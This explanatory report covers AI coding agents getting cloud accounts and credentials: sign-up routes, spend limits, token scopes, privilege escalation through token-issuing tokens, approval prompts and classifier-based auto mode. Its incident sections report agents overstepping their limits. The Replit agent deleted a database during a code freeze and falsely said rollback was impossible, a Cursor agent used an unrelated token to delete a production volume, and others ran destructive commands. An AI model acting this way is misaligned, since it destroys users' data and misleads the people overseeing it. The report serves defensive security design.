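| Step | Older AWS sign-up | Cloudflare through Stripe | Temporary Cloudflare account | New AWS sign-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the account | Person fills in a form | Cloudflare, when the agent asks for a service | Cloudflare, when the agent deploys | Agent can start it; person completes it |
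| Prove identity | Emailed code and phone code | Stripe vouches for the signed-in user | Nobody, until the claim | Existing login and emailed code |
| Accept terms | Person | Person | Person, when signing up to claim | No separate step in AWS's instructions |
| Add payment | Person gives a card | Person, if Stripe has no card | None for the first hour | Credits; AWS may ask for a card |
| Get a first credential | Person signs in through the browser or creates a key | Stripe's tool receives it | Wrangler receives it | Command-line tool receives it after the browser sign-in |
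| Built-in limit | None on spending | $100 a month per provider | Deletion after 60 minutes | Credits, then an optional spend limit |

An agent working alone can get through only one of these columns, and it ends up with a site that disappears.

### Alerts, credits and hard limits

The bottom row of the table has become more important as the others have become easier. If a person no longer fills in a card form for each provider, something else has to stop an agent from overspending.

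Until recently, the usual safeguard was a billing alert. Heaton (2026), in *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, points out that if the email arrives at midnight on a Saturday, charges build up until someone reads it on Monday. If an agent has started machines costing $10 an hour and the user reads the email at nine on Monday morning, the delay costs 33 × $10 = $330. Heaton also cites the developer Simon Willison, who argues that hard caps should become the default almost everywhere because coding assistants make it so easy to start software that calls paid services and then forget about it. Google similarly explains its new caps by saying that a short prompt can set off a long chain of work, so the old ways of estimating a bill no longer apply.

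AWS announced hard spending limits in September 2026. A project's owner sets its maximum monthly cost, and AWS sends warnings at 50%, 75% and 90% of that limit. At 100%, AWS pauses the project and stops its resources. With a limit of $40, the tennis club would get warnings at $20, $30 and $36. The limit excludes tax, so with a 20% sales tax the final bill could reach $48.

Pausing the project would also take the club's booking page offline, perhaps during a tournament, because of a mistake in an unrelated part of the project. For a club, this is clearly better than an open-ended bill, but an online shop might decide otherwise. A sensible compromise would be to put the agent's experiments in a separate project with a low spending limit and keep the live site in one with a high limit.

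AWS offers these limits only to accounts opened through the new sign-up that are on the Paid Plan. Most existing customers opened their accounts the older way, and AWS's comparison lists spend limits as unavailable for those. So the customers with the largest accounts, where an agent could do the most expensive damage, still depend largely on alerts and their own controls. Even in the new accounts, the owner has to set a limit, whereas Stripe's $100 limit applies unless the user changes it. That difference probably matters more than the exact amounts, because the people most likely to leave an agent unattended with a new account are also likely to skip an optional setting.

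### The dispute over removing the steps

Cloudflare's case for this rests on agents that run in the background, which Chatterjee and colleagues say are becoming the norm. They are open about the commercial motive, adding that an agent stuck at a sign-in page "may choose to deploy elsewhere". If agents pick the provider, the one with the easiest sign-up wins customers who never compared the options. They also argue that agents work by trial and error, as described earlier, and so need somewhere cheap to try things. But Cloudflare gives no figures for how many agents get stuck at sign-up, or how often users would have preferred them to stop there.

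Ganglani objects that the old steps were also checks on spending and ownership, and mainly asks who approved the agent's authority to spend. For an individual, it was more or less the person who typed the prompt. In a company, the answer is less clear. If an employee asks an agent to try something on AWS and the agent starts a sign-up, the resulting account belongs to the employee's own Google or GitHub login. Because the account is outside the company's AWS organization, the company's rules don't apply to it and its administrators can't see it.

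Employees could always do this with their own card, but they usually claim the money back, and the finance department learns about the account from the expense claim. With $100 or more in free credits and no card, the company may not find out until months later, when the credits have run out and something people rely on is about to stop. The tennis club could have a similar problem if a volunteer's agent opens the account with the volunteer's own login and the volunteer then moves away. AWS lets the owner add collaborators to a project, but someone has to think of doing this before the volunteer leaves.

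AWS says that customers incur no charges until they upgrade to the Paid Plan, so the upgrade is a spending checkpoint for free accounts. Ganglani's warning that new accounts can run up charges beyond the free credits is therefore slightly overstated. It applies after the upgrade, and to anyone AWS places on the Paid Plan from the start.

Ganglani also complains that it becomes hard to tell a person's actions from an agent's. The sample log entries that AWS published with `aws login` support this, at least for the sign-in. They record the user's role, the browser and the version of the command-line tool, but not whether a person or an agent typed the command. Ganglani says that AWS already has tools that fix most of these problems, but that users have to turn them on and the one-prompt route skips them. The argument is therefore more about defaults than about whether agents should be able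 to start a sign-up.

*An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services He Never Asked For* (Smith, 2026), a story from September, reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for unrelated AWS services, and he wasn't sure what else it had changed. Having to fill in a card form would have given Posta a natural chance to notice the sign-up. However, this is one person's anecdote, and an agent with access to an existing AWS account could do the same without any of the new routes.

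The day after Cloudflare and Stripe launched their route, David Shipley of Beauceron Security raised a different worry in a Computerworld report (2026). Security companies and the police keep shutting down criminals' websites and servers, so criminals have to keep setting up new ones. Shipley argued that anything that makes this faster is a great help to them. The Stripe route partly answers this, since each account is linked to a Stripe user and a means of payment, and Cloudflare can close it like any other. But that link doesn't slow criminals down, which was Shipley's concern. The objection seems stronger against the temporary accounts that came a few weeks later, because Cloudflare doesn't know who is behind those sites. The one-hour limit and the restrictions on what such accounts can do reduce the risk, but only Cloudflare can measure by how much.

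Accounts that one company opens at another have drawn complaints before. A commenter on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, recalled that the hosting company Fly.io used to create accounts at Sentry, an error-tracking service, which customers could reach only through Fly.io and could not transfer. The commenter also said that databases set up through Vercel, another host, had led to painful migrations, and concluded that half an hour of manual set-up is worth the time. Cloudflare's design looks better on this point, because the new account is tied to the user's own email address. But customers won't know whether the account would still work without Stripe until they try to leave.

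### When the person now acts

People still do most of the human steps, but at a different time, and a few steps are no longer needed because someone already did them for another purpose. Suppose an agent needs five providers. Normally, the user would open an account, verify their identity, accept an agreement, enter a card and create a token for each one, which makes 25 steps. Through Stripe, if every provider requires the user to accept its terms as Cloudflare does, the user signs in once, adds a card once and accepts five agreements. That makes seven steps, and providers have a legal reason to keep the five agreements.

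The timing of the identity and payment steps depends on the route. With Stripe, they happen earlier, possibly by years. A shop owner who gave Stripe a card in 2023 to pay for something else has already done these steps for a Cloudflare account opened in 2026. Similarly, a company whose administrator created an AWS organization long ago has already done them for new AWS accounts, which its agent can now add with one call. With temporary Cloudflare accounts, the steps come later, when someone wants to keep what the agent built. On AWS's new sign-up, they stay at the beginning but are shorter, because Google or GitHub has done part of the work.

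Users who authorize payment earlier have less information. Someone who signs in to Stripe before the agent has read Stripe's catalog agrees to purchases that neither of them has thought of yet, and can decide in advance only how large those purchases may be, whereas someone filling in a card form for a database knows what the card will pay for. With a temporary account, the user sees the finished site before giving a name or a card. That is probably the better order for a small job like the booking page, as long as the treasurer is awake to provide those details.

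## What a token permits and who can widen it

Once an agent has a token, the provider checks every request against existing rules. What the agent can do depends on those rules and on whether the token lets it change them.

### How a provider decides on one request

*Securing non-human identities* (Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, April 2026) compares a credential to a passport and a policy to a visa. On AWS, a rule in a policy allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, sometimes only under stated conditions. The rule often doesn't name an identity, because an administrator attaches the whole policy to a role.

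Suppose the tennis club keeps its web pages in a storage bucket named `club-site` and gives the agent a role for updating them. This invented policy would do:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::club-site/*",
      "Condition": {
        "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2027-01-01T00:00:00Z"}
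      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

If the role has no other policies, AWS would answer four requests from the agent like this:

| Request | Answer | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the page of opening hours today | Allowed | The first rule covers the action, the file and the date |
| Replace the same page on January 2, 2027 | Refused | The condition no longer holds, so no rule allows it |
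| Upload a file to `club-backups` | Refused | No rule mentions that bucket |
| Delete the bookings database | Refused | The second rule forbids it |

An administrator can fix the refused upload by adding a rule, but to let the agent delete the database, somebody would have to remove the explicit denial, because an explicit denial overrides any permission. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* describes a similar case, in which a user named Carlos tries to save a file to a bucket of logs. AWS checks for denials first, finds one, and refuses the request.

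A policy lists operations rather than outcomes, so whoever writes one has to consider the worst use of each operation it allows. This policy doesn't let the agent delete a page, but the agent could replace every page with an empty file, and the club would lose them all unless the bucket keeps old versions.

When Cloudflare refuses an agent's request, it now includes a link to the operation's documentation, which lists the accepted permissions. Cloudflare's *Changelog* suggests that an agent use this to start an approval request. The agent can then tell the treasurer exactly which permission to add, and the treasurer decides whether to add it.

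### The agent's real ceiling

A token's list of permissions understates what an agent can do if one of them is the power to grant more. To find the real ceiling, start with the permissions the token holds, P₀. Then add everything that these let the agent grant to itself, including through a new token, and repeat:

Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ ∪ G(Pₙ)

Here G(P) is the set of permissions that a holder of P can obtain without asking anyone. The ceiling is the set you have when a round adds no new permissions, which always happens eventually because a provider has a finite number of them.

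Take two Cloudflare tokens that belong to a user who can publish sites, edit domain records and delete stored files.

| | Token for publishing | Token for issuing tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting permissions | Publish | Issue tokens |
| Added in round 1 | Nothing | Publish, edit domain records, delete stored files |
| Added in round 2 | | Nothing |
| Ceiling | Publish | Everything the user can do |

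Each token starts with one permission. The one on the right can't change a website directly, but Cloudflare warns that such a token "can create tokens with access to any of a user's resources". Cloudflare recommends giving it no other permissions and limiting it to certain IP addresses or a short life. Leaving out other permissions keeps people from using the token for everyday work, but hardly reduces the access someone could gain by creating new tokens with it.

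A second round of granting permissions adds nothing because the user has no more to pass on. Redbridgenet, a web company in the San Francisco Bay Area, reports in *One token, two accounts* (2026) that Cloudflare rejects any attempt to use a token to create another that can manage tokens. This prevents a chain of token-issuing tokens, but a token can still grant permissions it lacks. Redbridgenet's first token could only create tokens, and it created one with wide powers over two accounts. Redbridgenet's interpretation of the rule, that a limited credential can't hand out more than it has, is therefore too broad.

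In October 2026, Cloudflare added a stricter way to create tokens that belong to an account rather than a user. An administrator can now let other members create them, but only with permissions those members already have. However, Cloudflare applies this limit when a member creates the token, so the token could apparently keep permissions that its creator later loses. If a club volunteer steps down, somebody should check which tokens they made.

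A token's limits also include how long access lasts. If a credential that lasts an hour can issue one that lasts a year, its holder effectively has a year of access.

### Forty sites and two tokens

For the developer behind Levelbrook's forty-odd one-command deployments, the real work was deciding what the agent's credentials should allow.

Levelbrook first planned to use a single token for publishing sites and editing domain records. This failed because the sign-in built into Cloudflare's command-line tool can't edit domain records. Levelbrook then concluded that the plan was a bad idea anyway, because mistakes with domain records are much more serious than a bad deployment. A person would use one login for both jobs, but Levelbrook calls that "a habit, not a requirement" and made two tokens, neither of which can do the other's job.

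An agent that can read both the deployment token and the domain token at once has the permissions of both, so separating them brings the full benefit only if the agent gets the domain token just for the jobs that need it. Even without that precaution, a mistaken deployment can't touch the domain, and a leak of one token doesn't expose the other.

Even the publishing token probably covers more than one site. Cloudflare's token policies apply to a user, an account or a domain, and its hosting projects belong to an account, so an agent updating one of the forty sites could presumably overwrite the other thirty-nine. Cloudflare has introduced permissions for single resources in some products, such as its private network tunnels, but doesn't list hosting projects among them. A customer who wants a token for only one site can put that site in its own account. This has been easier since September,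 when Cloudflare began letting programs with a user's token create additional free accounts.

Levelbrook's narrow token also produced the misleading error described earlier, which was about listing accounts when only the account number was missing. The message is accurate, but it suggests the wrong fix. Giving the token permission to list accounts will probably get the deployment working, but it leaves the agent with a permission it never needed. Cloudflare's new documentation links could make this mistake more common, because they point to the permission for whatever operation Cloudflare refused. It helps to check whether the job needs that operation before widening the token.

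Redbridgenet, by contrast, uses a single token that covers two accounts and includes every permission except those for user profiles, billing and managing tokens. Redbridgenet acknowledges that one leak would expose both accounts, but accepts that risk to have only one secret to store and replace. Its script selects permissions by category, so whenever someone runs it again, the new token also covers any products that Cloudflare has launched since. Redbridgenet considers this an advantage, but for an agent's token it looks like a drawback, because the agent gains permissions that nobody decided to give it.

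A token can also permit few actions but apply to many accounts. By default, for example, Lane's script creates a token that can only read domain records, but can read them in every account the token's owner controls.

Redbridgenet tests each new token by listing its accounts, creating and deleting a storage area, and reading something in the second account. These are good tests of whether the token works. For a token meant to be narrow, it would make sense to add a harmless request that should fail, such as reading the records of a domain outside its scope.

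### Boundaries, denials and expiry

On AWS, the permissions boundaries and organization-wide policies described earlier still apply when the policies on a role turn out to be too generous. Neither grants anything. If A is what the role's own policies allow, B what the boundary allows, S what the organization allows and D everything that some rule explicitly denies, the role can do

(A ∩ B ∩ S) − D.

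If the permissions boundary on an agent's role allows only storage and databases, the agent can use only those services, even if someone later attaches a policy that allows everything.

The formula leaves out policies attached to resources. AWS explains that, for some kinds of identity, a bucket's own policy can allow access that the boundary doesn't. So if an action must never happen, explicitly denying it is safer than leaving it out of the boundary.

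A limit is only useful if the agent can't remove it, so the most reliable limits are set outside the account where the agent works. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* lists the denials that AWS applies to every user of its newer projects. No one in a project can close the account, remove it from its organization or change the roles that AWS manages, including the boundaries on those roles. AWS also blocks billing operations and changes to contact details. These denials apply even to an agent using the owner's sign-in, however broad the owner's permissions are. The spend limits described earlier rely partly on the same mechanism, since AWS denies operations such as starting new servers as a project nears its limit.

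An expiry date limits how long a mistake or theft can cause harm. Cloudflare's tokens don't expire by default, according to its *Restrict token use*. Releasebot's *Docs Collections Updates & Release Notes* reports that the form for creating user tokens has offered preset expiry dates and IP address limits since November. People are therefore at least more likely to notice these options.

When an agent connects to AWS's MCP server through OAuth, its access tokens last at most an hour. If an administrator revokes the agent's authorization at 2:05, a token issued at 2:00 can still work until 3:00. AWS says that to stop the agent immediately, the administrator has to add a rule denying requests from that sign-in session.

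Providers can also cancel a token once it leaks. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, counted more than 28 million secrets published on GitHub in one year, according to Hutchings and colleagues. Cloudflare's newer tokens begin with a recognizable prefix and end with a checksum calculated from the rest of the token, so a scanner can tell a real token from a random string. If GitHub reports one in a public repository, Cloudflare revokes it automatically. For private repositories, GitHub only notifies the owner, who has to deal with the token. Older tokens still work but lack the new format, so customers have to replace them to benefit fully.

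### How AWS marks requests from its MCP server

All of these limits apply equally to an agent and to anyone else who holds the same credential. AWS policies can also treat some agents' requests differently. When a request comes through one of AWS's managed MCP servers, AWS attaches two labels, and a policy can use either as a condition. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for all such requests, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` gives the server's name.

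In one of AWS's examples, a policy lets its holder read storage but denies deletion if the request came through MCP. If another policy lets the role delete, a developer could share the role with an agent and keep deletion rights that the agent lacks. An organization can also use the label to block all operations through these servers in every account.

However, the labels show how a request reached AWS, not who made it. If a coding agent runs the AWS command-line tool in a terminal, AWS adds no label, and the request looks like the developer's own. So the labels are most useful for an agent that has no terminal, such as an assistant in a chat window. For Claude Code or Codex, a separate role with fewer permissions is a firmer limit.

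Companies that started early may also be relying on a rule that no longer blocks agents. AWS used to have separate permissions for using its MCP server, and a company could deny them to keep agents out. AWS now says these permissions have no effect and that customers should rewrite such denials with the new labels.

Logs contain more detail than the labels when an agent connects through OAuth. They record the program that requested access and its sign-in session, so administrators can match later operations to the authorization behind them. This partly addresses Ganglani's complaint that people's and agents' actions look alike.

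### Projects where code can reach everything

In its newer projects, AWS gives an app broad permissions from the start. When AWS runs a customer's own code, such as a Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on demand), it can't know in advance which services the code will call, so a feature named role manager creates a role for the code with a ready-made policy, PowerUserAccess. According to AWS, this policy gives access to AWS services but not to IAM, organization or account settings. The code starts with broad permissions but is not meant to be able to add to them, the reverse of the token-issuing token.

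With role manager, nobody has to write the app's policies, which is step 7 of the tennis club's job and one that agents tend to do badly. Role manager could also reduce how much access the agent itself could gain. With fine-grained roles, an agent that sets up an app needs permission to create roles and attach policies, and those permissions can expand its access the most. Creating a new role through role manager still requires them, because AWS checks each step against the caller's permissions. But if a suitable role already exists, the caller needs only permission to read it and its template. An administrator might therefore create the role once and let the agent reuse it without being able to create others.

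The main drawback is that nothing separates the parts of a project. If an attacker found a flaw in the booking page that let them run their own code, they could read every file and change every database in the project, including the list of members. A fine-grained role could have limited them to the bookings. Anyone the owner adds to a project can also use all of its resources. The club can restore some separation by keeping its membership records in a second project. According to AWS, resources in different projects can't reach each other unless the owner turns on access for particular ones.

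AWS recommends role manager for building and testing, and advises customers to turn it off and narrow the roles before an app goes live. In the newer projects, the owner can turn it off only after activating what AWS calls advanced features. According to AWS, activation is irreversible and removes any spend limit. It also gives the owner full control of permissions and access to IAM Access Analyzer, which suggests a narrower policy for each role based on its past activity.

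The club could narrow just the booking page's role and keep its spend limit, a smaller step that would suit it better. AWS says that editing a single role removes it from role manager's control and preserves the changes. This appears to work in the newer projects too, because AWS's fixed denials protect only the roles that AWS manages itself.

### Pipelines that hold the credential

Another way to limit an agent is never to give it the credential at all. Many companies already deploy through a pipeline, a service that tests and releases code automatically. With an agent, it would work like this:

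1. The agent writes a change and submits it to the code repository.
2. The pipeline runs the tests, and a person reviews the change if the company requires it.
3. The pipeline obtains temporary credentials and deploys the change.
4. The agent reads the pipeline's log and submits a correction if something failed.

The agent can't print the credential in a transcript or use it for some other purpose, because it never has it.

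Gateways do the same for individual requests. ToolHive, a gateway made by Stacklok, exchanges proof of a user's company sign-in for temporary AWS credentials whose role depends on the user. Aembit sells a proxy that adds the credential to an agent's request on its way to the server. According to AWS News Feed (2026), an administrator can complete the authorization when connecting a new tool to AWS's own gateway, and people who use the gateway can browse its tools without signing in to each one. These sources describe how the products should work but don't test how well they do.

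Keeping the credential from the agent makes it harder to steal but does not by itself reduce what the agent can do. The agent can still benefit from every permission that the pipeline will use on its behalf. If the pipeline has full administrator rights and deploys whatever the agent submits, the agent in practice has those rights too. A company therefore still has to give the pipeline a narrow role, and it should keep the pipeline's instructions where the agent can't change them without a review.

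Pipelines also slow down an agent that works by trial and error. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 needed about 4.5 tries on average to deploy a template. With a ten-minute pipeline, that would take about 45 minutes, not counting any wait for a reviewer. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent its own credential for a test account and make it use the pipeline for the live site.

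An agent on a server with no browser and no user present can also obtain short-lived access. In July 2026, Classmethod (2026) described a command that exchanges existing AWS credentials for an OAuth token to use with AWS's MCP server. The token lasts an hour, or less if the underlying session ends sooner, and grants no permissions beyond those of the original credentials. The server still needs those credentials first, so somebody has to decide what role it gets.

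### Grants that stay with people and providers

An agent that has reached the limit of its permissions has to ask someone else for more. In 2026, providers let programs submit more of these requests and, in some cases, get an answer without a person being involved.

| What the agent needs | Who decides | Can a program ask? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another Cloudflare account token | Cloudflare, automatically, if a member with the right role asks | Yes, since October 2026 |
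| Another free Cloudflare account | Cloudflare, automatically | Yes, since September 2026 |
| A higher AWS quota | AWS | Yes |
| A Cloudflare upload limit above 5 GB | Cloudflare's staff | No, the customer contacts them |
| Permission for a user to connect agents to AWS through OAuth | The company's administrator | A program with the administrator's rights can grant it |
| Registration of a new agent product with AWS | AWS | No, the developer contacts AWS support |
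| Advanced features for a new AWS project | The project's owner | AWS describes only a manual procedure |

In AWS's newer projects, an agent can request a higher quota with `RequestServiceQuotaIncrease` if its own permissions allow it, because the fixed denials there don't block the quota service. AWS still decides whether to grant the increase, but an agent that runs out of processors at night can file the request and work on something else instead of leaving a note for its user.

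Before a company employee can approve an agent's connection to AWS's MCP server through OAuth, an administrator must give the employee two permissions, one to authorize an agent and one to create tokens for it. If the administrator withholds them, only the root user, who doesn't need them, can connect an agent this way. AWS also lets only approved agent programs register for this kind of access, which affects companies that have built their own agents but not users of well-known products.

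Since August, developers of programs that connect to Cloudflare have been able to mark some permissions as optional, and users who give consent themselves can decline these. But Cloudflare's consent page selects them by default, so a user who clicks through without reading grants everything the program asked for.

The provider's staff still have to approve a few grants. AWS Managed Services, which runs AWS accounts for customers, can review and apply changes to roles and policies automatically. According to AWS's *Automated IAM Provisioning With Read-Write Permissions*, AWS must first manually approve turning this on, which it expects to take 240 minutes. An automated review then checks each change against fixed rules, so a customer's agent might wait that long once and then no longer need a person for changes that pass the review.

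## Approval prompts, and accidents when agents held broad access

A cloud provider carries out any request that its rules permit, including one the user would have refused. The agent's own software can stop such a request by asking the user or by having a second model review it.

### What triggers a prompt

Anthropic gives Claude Code several permission modes, which set what the agent can do without asking. In the manual mode described earlier, an agent building the tennis club's site would ask at almost every step, because most cloud actions are shell commands. A prompt might look like this simplified, invented one:

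```
Run this command?
  aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier club-db-2 ...

  > Yes
    Yes, and don't ask again
    Yes, and switch to auto mode
    No
```

The user sees the exact command, but not whether `club-db-2` is left over from a failed attempt or holds the members' bookings. To find out, the user has to look in the dashboard or ask the agent.

The two middle answers reduce later prompts. According to Claude Code Playbook's *Permission Modes*, "don't ask again" lasts until the session ends for file edits, but for a shell command it continues to apply in that project. A user who chooses it once may still be approving the same kind of command months later.

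OpenAI's Codex runs the agent's commands in a sandbox that limits what they can reach, and a separate policy sets when it asks for approval. Network access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, so a call to a cloud provider has to go outside the sandbox. Codex asks before making such a call under the `on-request` policy, but OpenAI says it doesn't stop for approval under `never`.

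If a script starts Claude Code without a user present and sets no permission mode, the software denies every action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. Someone therefore has to decide what the agent may do before leaving it to run overnight.

### Software that answers in the user's place

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic has since made this the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Each action goes through these steps, with some exceptions:

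1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user has set for allowing, denying or asking about particular commands.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier doesn't see the agent's own commentary, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
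4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries something else or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting.

The classifier's default block list includes production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, grants of IAM permissions, changes to domain records and `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything Terraform manages. For the tennis club, it would block steps 7 and 8 and possibly step 10.

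The user can clear many of these blocks by naming the action and its target in the conversation, as in "Delete the test database club-db-2" rather than "clean up". An approval normally covers one action. Auto mode therefore still needs a person to approve many risky steps, but the person can do so in the original request instead of answering a prompt later.

A user can also set limits in the conversation, for example by telling the agent not to deploy before a review. The classifier enforces the limit by rereading the conversation, so it can miss the limit if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which applies in every mode.

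Codex has a similar option, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in which a separate agent answers requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. It weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests.

### How often people say yes

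Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company's earlier post on how it built auto mode gave 93%. Neither post describes the sample or period behind its figure, so the difference may not be a trend.

Many users have also cut down the number of prompts they get:

- A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks.
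- 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule of their own that allows some shell commands. Most of these rules seem to be very broad. Many let the agent run any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The figures cover all interactive use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and come from a larger privacy-preserving study of millions of interactions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have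 moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The data predates the switch to auto mode as the default, so the share of work that runs without a prompt is almost certainly higher now.

Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, as OpenAI's software does. A 97% approval rate therefore doesn't by itself show that people are careless. The rate would be fine if the other 3% contained the dangerous commands, so the important measure is how many dangerous commands people catch.

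### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic commissioned a study of this from a research vendor, with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor swapped the text of one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. Its totals imply this breakdown:

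| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943 of them, or 89.6%, so a typical tester added almost nothing to auto mode. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

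Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and people would presumably read prompts more carefully if their own databases were at risk. But they would have to be several times more careful to match the software, and the decline over a session is to be expected when people answer dozens of prompts.

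Evidence from real use is consistent with this but harder to interpret. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. These figures cover only flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode. If they switch to manual mode for important work, that could explain part of the gap.

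Auto mode does less well on an agent's real misjudgments. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, the classifier let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When the classifier let an action through, it had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, though mainly against deliberate attacks.

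Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. People in a study caught about one dangerous command in seven, but reading one important change carefully is a different task from answering dozens of approval prompts in an afternoon.

### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with the agent on Replit, a platform for making and hosting apps. He had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without approval. According to SaaStr, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. Fortune (2025) reports that this deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

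Replit's platform gave the agent direct access to the app's database, without a separate token for the live data. At the time, each app had only one database, used for both testing and live use. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent could still delete anything in the database.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and reported that it had worked, in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and production. Replit now documents an option to create a production database when the user first publishes an app, after which changes made in the editor don't directly affect live data.

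### Kiro and the AWS disruption of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent make certain changes two months earlier. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers.

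Amazon's *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* blames a misconfigured role and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption. The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

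The two accounts conflict less than the title of Amazon's post suggests. Amazon concedes that AI tools were involved, though it calls this a coincidence, and its post doesn't describe what Kiro did. An AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro by default requests authorization before any action. If so, someone either approved the change or had turned off those requests, and Amazon hasn't said which.

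The newspaper's claim of a second incident remains unresolved. Amazon first said it hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false. Both statements could be true if the event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

No account mentions lost data. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production.

### A course platform destroyed by Terraform, February 2026

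Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site that offers data courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes using Claude Code and Terraform to move a different, small website to AWS. The agent advised keeping the two projects separate, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Terraform records what it has created in a state file, and Grigorev's was on an old laptop. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started to create everything again. Grigorev noticed that the list of new resources was far too long, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. While the agent was doing this, he copied the old state file to the new machine, and the agent replaced the current one with it.

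Then the agent proposed running `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform should remove what it had created. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. But Terraform was now working from the record of the live course platform, so it deleted the network, the servers, a database holding two and a half years of students' work, and the automated snapshots.

Grigorev doesn't list the credential's permissions, but it could evidently delete all of this. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his dashboard and, 24 hours after the deletion, restored the data, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

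Fortune (2026) also covered the accident. Grigorev calls it his own fault and no longer lets an agent run Terraform commands.

### PocketOS and a token made for domains, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies and kept its data at the hosting company Railway. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a single deletion request. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to erase the volume's backups too.

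PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. According to Crane, Railway's token form had no warning that the token could also delete data. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, so on Saturday morning rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

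Crane wrote this before Railway had found the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and says the company has recovered the database, which Tom's Hardware also reports. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could undo the deletion, but its API deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

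Crane says that every Railway token gives full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that the form didn't make the choice obvious. These narrower tokens mainly limit which workspace or project an agent can act in, rather than what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains needs access to the production project, so an agent using it could presumably still have deleted the production volume. Preventing that would have required a token restricted to domain operations.

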